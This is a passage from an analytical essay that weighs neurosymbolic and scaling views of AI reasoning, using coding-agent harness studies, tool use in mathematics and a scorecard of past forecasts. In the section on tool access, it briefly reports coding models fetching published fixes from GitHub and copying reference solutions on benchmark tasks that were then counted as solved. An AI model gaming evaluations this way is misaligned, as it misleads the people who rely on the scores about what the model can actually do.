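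Branch points measure how many decisions a function makes, not how much programming knowledge it contains. A function with a branch for each kind of network failure can have hundreds of them without containing any knowledge that would help fix a bug. The nesting is also more likely a sign of poor engineering than of deliberate design. Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, counted 64,464 lines with no automated tests, and Marcus calls the symbolic part "a mess". According to gentic.news, the giant function resulted from Anthropic's push to have AI write all its code; if so, a language model largely wrote what was supposed to be a return to hand-crafted symbolic AI.

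Marcus's broader point, that calling code counts as symbolic AI, is stronger than his example, since a coding agent that couldn't run programs would be much less useful. Claude Code is therefore neurosymbolic under the broader definitions of the term. This classification doesn't explain where its ability comes from, but researchers can investigate that by changing the harness and the model separately.

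### One model in several harnesses

If the hand-written code makes Claude Code good, a strong model should do much worse in a simple harness, and a weak model should do well in Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran seven models in three harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long instructions, special file tools and automatic summaries of long conversations. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and an attempt ends when the conversation becomes too long.

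The table shows results for four of the models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Each number is how many tasks a model solved in one run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 27, 27 | 24, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 18, 18 | 22, 19 |
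| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 11 | 11, 10 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 tasks with only a command line, while the Qwen model solved 10 or 11 in Claude Code. Across all seven models, Claude Code averaged 0.4 percentage points above mini-SWE-agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Liu and Han's best idea was to repeat runs without changing anything. At the median, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Earlier studies had found gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses, but almost all of those studies ran each combination only once. In one of them, a harness scored 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how thoroughly the researchers connected it to the benchmark.

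A harness may still matter, because an experiment with only 45 tasks would miss a difference of a dozen points about half the time. On a larger set, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 2 points with Opus 5.5 (90% interval 0.4 to 3.9). OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with one Qwen model, whose answers it cut off at a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

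Hand-written code helps most when the model is short of memory. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of conversation, far less than current models can handle. One version of the harness kept the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled, which raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same harness, unchanged, also helped three other models. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that the value of each component depends on the model's ability and on how much text it can hold. The bitter lesson implies that such gains are temporary, since a model with more memory has less need for this code.

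Other comparisons also found that the model matters more than the harness. Liu and Han cite a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness. Part of that difference is expected, because twelve scores usually span a wider range than five. If scores follow a bell curve, the range would be about 1.4 times as wide, so twelve harnesses would be expected to span about 7 points, still less than half the models' range. In a test of open-weight models, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) attributed 2.7% of the variation in outcomes to the model, 0.3% to the harness and 32% to the choice of task.

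The choice of harness affects token use more than the number of tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested three harnesses with two models and found that the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. A harness also does work that a pass rate can't measure. In the repeat of the Fermat proof, for example, a classifier checked every command before it ran.

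This evidence counts against Marcus's claim about print.ts, but not against symbolic tools. mini-SWE-agent's command line can run Python, search files and execute a project's tests, so even the minimal harness gives the model access to a lot of exact software. Liu and Han found that a strong model needs little hand-written code between itself and those tools.

### Switching the tools off

The effect of removing the tools altogether depends on the task. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o4-mini model already scored 92.7% without tools on AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. With a Python interpreter it scored 99.5%, which eliminated more than 90% of the remaining errors. Python is particularly useful on AIME because a program can often find the answer by trying every possibility, a method that doesn't work for Olympiad proofs.

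When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported scores of about 25% without tools and about 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The tools included web search as well as code. Finding a fact on the internet is not symbolic reasoning, so the gain is weaker support for the neurosymbolic account than it appears.

Internet access can distort coding results even more. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, and the researchers discarded those runs. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied reference solutions on 351 tasks that counted as solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of them. Comparing results with and without tools is therefore informative only if the tools can't provide the answer directly.

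A computer-checked proof requires a checker by definition, so there is no version without the tool to compare. AlphaGeometry also needed its symbolic engine, which solved 14 problems without any model. On the 2025 Olympiad, a model without an engine did as well as one with an engine. The tool therefore contributes most to tasks with exact rules and many steps, and least where the solution is mostly a good idea that a person can judge.

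### Do any of these systems use differentiable logic?

In a differentiable logic system, the exact part would have to send back a gradient. The table lists what it sends back in each of these systems:

| System | Learned part | Exact part | What the exact part sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Suggests points and lines | Geometry engine | Training examples, then new facts |
| AlphaProof | Suggests proof steps | Lean | Acceptance or rejection, which training uses as a reward |
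| Fermat proof | Plans and writes Lean | Lean | Error messages as text |
| Classification of simple groups | Writes Lean | Lean | Acceptance or rejection |
| Claude Code | Writes code and commands | Command line, file tools | Output as text |

None of these systems sends a gradient through its symbolic tools. Martin's list of tools for the repeat of the Fermat proof includes nothing differentiable, and the harnesses that Liu and Han tested don't either. OpenAI and Google haven't published the full designs of their 2025 Olympiad models, but both companies describe general language models that write ordinary prose.

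The intrinsic-cost explanation fits these systems best because it predicts that logic will run as an ordinary program outside the training loop. AlphaProof is a partial exception because Lean takes part in its training. But Lean only checks one specific proof at a time and never sums probabilities over all possible proofs.

The general-methods explanation also fits the evidence well. Learned suggestions beat hand-written ones in AlphaGeometry, and a stronger model succeeded without Prove2Me. The tools that survived were mostly general software, such as Lean and the command line, with Mathlib as the main exception.

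The circumstance explanation is harder to reconcile with this record. Google DeepMind could have built a large version of its differentiable rule learner for mathematics, but it built AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof instead. Its engineers may have chosen Lean partly because it already had a large library and an active community, so earlier investment may still have influenced the choice. But most of that investment went into symbolic software, which made exact logic more attractive than differentiable logic.

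These products also come from areas that suit tool use unusually well. A computer can easily run code or check a proof millions of times, so a training method that needs 570 attempts to estimate one derivative is practical. A differentiable program could still be worthwhile in a hospital or a chemistry laboratory, where each attempt may take days and each label may need an expert.

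## What each side predicted about reasoning in large models

Both sides now claim coding agents and proof-writing systems as evidence, but it is easier to explain a successful product after it appears than to adjust a forecast already made. Between 2018 and 2026, skeptics and supporters of neural networks published predictions about what larger models would and wouldn't be able to do. Few of these can be scored properly, because a prediction needs both a date and some possible result that would count against it.

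### What Marcus expected neural networks to lack

Marcus (2018) argued in *Deep Learning* that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI with roughly the breadth and flexibility of a person. He listed ten weaknesses of deep learning but described most of them as limits "thus far". He also conceded that with infinite data and computing power "there might be little need for any other technique".

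His main argument came from an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a binary number from input to output, using only even numbers, so the last digit was always 0. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly, but when given 1111 (15), they returned 1110 (14). They had learned to put a 0 in the last place every time, whereas a person would see that the rule is to copy every digit. The gradient changes each weight on an input in proportion to that input, so the weights on the last input, which was always 0, never changed during training.

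Marcus concluded that neural networks can interpolate between their training examples but can't extend a rule beyond them. A small network trained the same way would still fail to do this today. In 2026, Chen and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned models failed on images with more objects than any training image contained. But a language model trained on much of the internet gets far fewer questions that fall outside its training data.

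In his article, Marcus asked everyday questions, such as whether a polyester shirt would do as a salad ingredient, and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or the pin. He took such questions as a sign that "entirely different sorts of tools are needed, along with deep learning". He also asked how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and wrote, "No training set will tell us that." Current language models answer all of these questions without tools. Marcus also invented the word "schmister", for a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, to illustrate his claim that deep learning couldn't learn a concept from a definition. Two years later, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could read the definition of an invented word and use it in a sentence.

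Marcus also proposed four larger challenges:

- **Science questions.** In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's program Aristo answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam, mostly thanks to new language models.
- **Comprehension.** A system would have to answer open-ended questions about any video, text or podcast. Current models can do much of this, but Marcus set no pass mark.
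- **Games.** Learning one game would have to improve a system's play in another that looked completely different. This is still open as a general ability.
- **Building things.** A robot would have to put up a tent or assemble a shelf from instructions. This also remains open. In Duggan and colleagues' experiment, only the purpose-built hybrid could finish a game with four blocks.

Marcus (2020) made a more testable claim in *The Next Decade in AI*. He wrote that unless AI systems reasoned over "detailed, structured, internal models" of the world, "they will forever resemble GPT-2", OpenAI's 2019 language model. In one of his tests, the prompt described six frogs on a log, then two leaving and three joining, and GPT-2 completed it by putting the number of frogs at seventeen. In another, it placed clothes left at the dry cleaner's "at my mom's house".

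A system that reasoned reliably without an internal model of the world would refute Marcus's claim, but it is hard to tell whether a system has such a model. Marcus wrote that GPT-2 had no explicit models, but a network can learn a model that nobody programmed into it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had learned to represent the positions of the pieces. If learned models count, today's language models are consistent with Marcus's claim.

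Marcus considered larger data sets and better architectures for systems like GPT-2, but concluded that "a more fundamental rethink is required". He recommended building in large amounts of explicit knowledge instead. GPT-2's successors learned to count the frogs in his example without that built-in knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with his advice.

Marcus also replied to Sutton, whose examples of general methods winning were games, speech and object recognition. He called these problems closed-ended, because the possible answers are limited, and argued that common sense is open-ended. The objection was fair in 2020. Language models have since extended Sutton's pattern to conversation and everyday reasoning, although they are less reliable there than a chess program is at chess.

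### Was there a wall in 2022?

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that AI would very likely need to return to manipulating symbols. He had some evidence. DeepMind had found that making language models larger improved truthfulness, reasoning and common sense less than other abilities. In the NetHack Challenge, a contest in a dungeon game with a new map each time, a purely symbolic program beat the best neural entries by about three to one.

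OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to Bill Gates five months later. In his February 2025 essay *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus acknowledged "one more huge advance" since 2022 and wrote that he hadn't anticipated how well Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing research reports, might work. But he considered the 2022 essay right in most other respects, because models still made reasoning errors and invented facts.

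His description of the forecast has shifted. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling "wouldn't get us to AGI". That idea is in the 2022 text, but it is different from predicting an imminent limit. If deep learning had been about to hit a wall, GPT-4 should have been a disappointment, whereas scaling could produce any number of huge advances and still fall short of AGI.

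GPT-4 is strong evidence against the earlier version but doesn't refute it outright, because that version was hedged with "may." After the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, Marcus claimed victory on the later version in *"Scale Is All You Need" Is Dead*: "I said it would never work. It didn't."

### GPT-3 and the language of Cyc

Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) with Marcus shortly before Lenat's death that year. They predicted that any trustworthy general AI would have to combine a language model with a more formal reasoner. They also described a small test of one possible combination, in which GPT-3 translated English into CycL, Cyc's logical language.

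The sentence was a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on September 25, 2022. GPT-3's translation looked like real CycL and briefly amazed the Cyc team. It included a blue object in Paris and a date with the right day, month and year. But it ended with `(touched ?object ?date)`, which connects the object to the date and leaves out the person. The team read it as meaning that the date touched the object. Several of the terms were also wrong, or had the wrong number or type of arguments.

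A correct translation has to treat the touching as an event, with a person, an object and a date attached to it:

```
there is an event e and an object x such that
    e is a touching, by you, of x, on September 25, 2022
    x is blue and is in the capital of France
```

Lenat and Marcus thought that GPT-3's CycL translation might still be close enough to be useful. Cyc could repair the formula, then check whether its existing knowledge proved or contradicted it. They also suggested improving the translator by using Cyc's ability to turn its own formulas into English. They could give a model the English, ask for the CycL and correct it against the original formula. Colelough, the computer scientist who has counted neurosymbolic papers, told Scientific American that the translation was "absolutely garbage".

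The test was a weak basis for a forecast even when the paper appeared, because it used only one sentence and GPT-4 had already been available for four months. Language models are now far better at writing in formal languages, as the Fermat proof in Lean shows. The agents in that project could also read error messages and try again, which GPT-3 apparently could not do with Cyc.

Lean is also easier to learn from because a large library of Lean code is public, whereas Cyc is a closed commercial system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this may be why Cyc has had little influence on AI research, but it still agrees with Lenat and Marcus that language models are untrustworthy and brittle.

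The forecast has done better than the test. People trust the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because a formal system checked it, though that system was Lean, not Cyc. A footnote by Lenat suggests one reason general logic played a smaller part in Cyc than its design implied. Cyc used a general theorem prover as a last resort, but the team switched it off about ten years before the paper, after noticing that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row.

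Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a task, the team often asked experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, then wrote a reasoner based on the answer. This fits the intrinsic-cost explanation, since a general search for proofs was too slow in such an expressive language. It also fits Sutton's complaint, since people had to supply the shortcuts. Lean mostly avoids the problem in these projects because the language model finds the proof and Lean only has to check it.

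### What the scaling laws forecast

The scaling laws of 2020 are often treated as a forecast that larger models would learn to reason. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, forecast something much narrower. They measured a language model's loss, the average of -ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a developer divides the computation C well between a larger model and more training, the loss follows the formula

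L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation, because 2²⁰ is about a million. It calls this "poor but predictable scaling".

According to Forethought's figures, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, for which the formula gives a 19% lower loss. A loss of 2.5, for example, would have fallen to about 2.0, raising the typical probability of the correct token from 8% to 13%. Nobody could have predicted from those numbers whether GPT-4 could count frogs.

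Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss "translates into improvement on relevant language tasks". They also expected diminishing returns, so diminishing returns can't settle their dispute with Marcus. The dispute depends on how much a small reduction in loss improves performance on those tasks, and for GPT-4 the improvement was evidently large.

Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their own formula would eventually fail. Their recipe spent most additional computation on larger models and relatively little on more text, so at some point the formula would predict a lower loss than that amount of text could support. They estimated that this would happen by about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Forethought estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵, more than 20 times the paper's central estimate.

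In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, as computation increases, model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Under Kaplan's 2020 recipe, 100 times as much computation would go to a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's, both would grow by a factor of 10. Kaplan's paper was right that loss would keep falling predictably, but wrong about how best to divide computation between model size and text.

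### From scaling laws to "The Game is Over!"

Others made larger claims. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published in November 2020, Hinton said that deep learning would "be able to do everything". Marcus quotes this in the Nautilus essay but leaves out Hinton's conditions. *Deep Learning will do Everything?* (2020), a blog post about the interview, reports that Hinton said there would have to be "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and "a massive increase in scale".

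With those conditions, Hinton's forecast isn't about scaling alone, and it is almost impossible to refute, because he can attribute any failure of neural networks to a missing breakthrough. He was more specific in 2016, when he said that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. According to Marcus, no radiologist had been replaced by March 2022. That forecast was about images rather than reasoning, but Hinton was too optimistic about how soon hospitals could do without radiologists.

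Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, went further in May 2022: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes this as the purest expression of the scaling view. But de Freitas still listed work to be done, including making models safer and more efficient, and the original post also mentioned better memory and new kinds of data. A supporter of scaling could argue that this work includes inventing many new methods.

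Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had helped make scaling popular, later described its limits. He told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to train on. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field had moved from an age of scaling back to an age of research. Sutskever was predicting the end of one way of training neural networks. He did not conclude that they needed hand-written rules, though Marcus counts him as a convert to Marcus's own view.

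Sara Hooker's work on the hardware lottery supports part of the circumstance explanation. Her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training computation and performance has become highly uncertain, partly because newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size. Better training methods can explain the small models' performance without any shift towards symbols. Forethought cites an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year.

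### Kautz's forecast

Kautz expected neurosymbolic hybrids to bring the next advance, and he preferred a neural network that calls a solver. If "next" means the first big advance after his lecture in February 2020, he was wrong. OpenAI released GPT-3 that summer. It did not call a solver, and GPT-4 didn't need one either.

Over a longer period, his forecast looks much better. Coding agents call interpreters, and the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean called a proof checker. He intended his design for expert reasoning, and tool use has worked best in mathematics and programming. The main difference is that the solver did the hard reasoning in his design, while today's models do much of it themselves and often use the tool to check or calculate.

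Seven Mental's *Henry Kautz*, a page in an online wiki, also attributes to Kautz the prediction that "there will be no third winter", meaning no third collapse in funding and interest. None had come by December 2026. In February 2025, Marcus told readers of Fortune to expect "a major correction, possibly soon". AI shares did fall sharply in autumn 2026, and Reuters described November 5 as technology stocks' darkest day in a year. The fall came about 20 months after Marcus's prediction, which fits "soon" only loosely, and share prices are poor evidence about whether models can reason.

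### Mathematics, tools and remaining failures

The largest change since most of these forecasts has been in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with definite answers run by Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. According to the news site QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Two months later, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's internal Claude models.

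These results don't isolate what a neural network can do alone. Epoch's usual set-up for FrontierMath lets a model run Python code to test special cases or do long calculations. Alpöge, a mathematician, worked with the models, and the Fermat and finite-group projects needed Lean by definition. The clearest result without tools is still OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

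That score contradicts part of Marcus's 2022 essay. He wrote that symbols were much better placed than neural networks to reason through complex scenarios, and that deep learning alone struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic".

The February 2025 Fortune article has proved more accurate. Marcus accepted that giving models more computing time to reason would help with mathematics and programming, because developers could generate large amounts of verified data in those fields. He thought this was "unlikely to work well" for the open-ended real world. Models have indeed improved most visibly in mathematics and programming. His explanation fits contest problems better than the Riemann hypothesis, though, because nobody had a verified proof of the hypothesis to train on.

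Reasoning failures persist. Utsho and colleagues and Pushkin and Abbé both found them in 2026 puzzle studies, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 failed some of Liu and Han's hardest programming tasks. In March 2026 Marcus called Claude Code "genuinely impressive" but wrote that it still made plenty of mistakes and couldn't be trusted.

He never set a threshold for reliability, so it is hard to say how many failures would be consistent with his forecasts. If a model answered 1,000 versions of the frog question without a mistake, we could be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 0.3%. That would be good enough for homework but not for air traffic control. People make mistakes too, so a forecast about reliability should specify both a task and an error rate.

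The table gives each forecast in its original words where they are short enough.

| Date | Forecast | What would count against it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | Marcus: deep learning "must be supplemented" to reach AGI | AGI from deep learning alone | Open, but models have passed many of his tests |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues: loss falls predictably with scale | Loss levelling off well before their estimated limit | Right about the trend, wrong about the recipe |
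| February 2020 | Kautz: the next advance is a hybrid, most likely a network that calls a solver | Networks without solvers advancing first | Late, but right about coding agents and proof systems |
| February 2020 | Kautz, according to Seven Mental: no third AI winter | A collapse in funding and interest | Correct so far |
| February 2020 | Marcus: without internal models, systems "will forever resemble GPT-2" | Reliable reasoning without such models | Depends on whether learned models count |
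| November 2020 | Hinton: deep learning will "be able to do everything" | A task that neural networks can never learn | Not yet true, and no deadline |
| March 2022 | Marcus: "we may already be running into scaling limits" | A large improvement from the next bigger model | GPT-4 counts strongly against it |
| May 2022 | De Freitas: "The Game is Over!" | A need for substantially new methods | Premature, since training on reasoning came later |
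| July 2023 | Lenat and Marcus: trustworthy general AI needs a formal reasoner | A trustworthy general AI without one | Open, with support from Lean |
| December 2024 | Sutskever: pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end" | Pretraining that keeps paying off in its old form | Pretraining continues, but other training matters more |
| February 2025 | Marcus: extra reasoning time is "unlikely to work well" in the open-ended world | Similar gains there as in mathematics | Plausible, but there is no agreed measure |
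| June 2025 | Marcus: language models will have their uses "at least for the next decade", but are not "a direct route" to AGI that transforms society for the good | Such an AGI built directly from language models | Open, and no deadline for the AGI claim |
| 2025 | Hooker: more training computation is a less dependable way to improve models | A stable link between computation and performance | Supported by strong small models, though large ones still lead |
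| March 2026 | Belle and Marcus: hybrids are "the most promising path" to robust reasoning | Better results from another approach | Too broad and too recent to score |

### How both sides' terms widened

In 2020 "scaling" meant training larger models on more text, with more computation, to predict the next token. Reasoning models added another stage of training. To train on the frog problem, for example, a model writes out its reasoning and a final answer many times, and an ordinary program compares each answer with the correct one, 7. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more likely. For a programming task, the checking program can run the model's code against a set of tests.

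None of the early forecasts described this clearly. Kaplan and colleagues studied only next-token prediction. In 2018, Marcus suggested unsupervised learning, symbols, ideas from psychology and harder challenges. Kautz came closest, because he said a network could learn from a solver's results without a gradient, but he expected the solver to do the reasoning.

Both sides have since claimed the method. Supporters of scaling point out that results improve with more computation. Forethought describes a chart from OpenAI in which the accuracy of its first reasoning model, o1, on a mathematics contest rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing power, both in training and while answering. If a tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points, for example, the next 15 require another tenfold increase. This is a kind of scaling, but it differs from the 2020 formula. If "scaling" covers every method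 that improves with computation, no successful use of a large computer can count as evidence against scaling.

In his February 2025 essay, Marcus notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used a "rule-based reward system" to verify some answers, and concludes, "Neurosymbolic for the win!" But a rule that checks whether an answer is correct contains no knowledge of how to reach it. By Marcus's standard, Krizhevsky's image network would nearly qualify as neurosymbolic too, since its training compared each output with a correct label. His claim is stronger when the check involves running code against tests, because the interpreter does real symbolic work. Even then, the rules only judge solutions that the network has learned to produce.

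"Pure scaling" has the reverse problem, because critics narrowed its meaning. The Fortune article is about adding more data and chips to the same kind of model. Under that definition, pure scaling failed as soon as developers changed the training, even though the new models were still neural networks and used more computation than ever. In 2020, Hinton had already called for conceptual breakthroughs, so a new training method doesn't count against his forecast.

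Judged strictly by what he wrote and what his words meant at the time, Marcus underestimated what larger neural networks would learn. They passed most of his everyday tests, GPT-4 came out soon after the supposed wall, and a model without tools reached gold-medal level in mathematics. But he was right that next-token prediction alone wouldn't deliver everything its supporters promised. On a more generous reading, he also deserves credit because developers did supplement language models with other techniques, many of the best systems use symbolic tools, and models still make reasoning errors.

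The scaling side also looks worse on a strict reading. The 2020 formula didn't predict reasoning, de Freitas declared the game over before the methods behind today's reasoning models existed, and Hinton's claim had no deadline. On a more generous reading, its supporters were right about the direction. Neural networks trained with far more computation came to reason well enough to help settle famous open problems, without anyone first giving them a theory of common sense. Hinton does best on this reading because he asked for both scale and new ideas.

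On a strict reading, Kautz got the order of events wrong, and networks do more of the reasoning than he expected. On a more generous reading, he described the basic arrangement of today's agents years before they became products.

In his 2018 article, Marcus listed several systems that combine neural networks with the operations of a computer as "tentative steps" towards hybrids. One was a differentiable interpreter for the programming language Forth. Its designers, including Rocktäschel and Riedel, replaced definite program states with soft ones so that gradient descent could fill in missing parts of a program. Marcus thought more work on such combinations could be "extremely valuable". Language models later benefited greatly from ordinary interpreters rather than differentiable ones.
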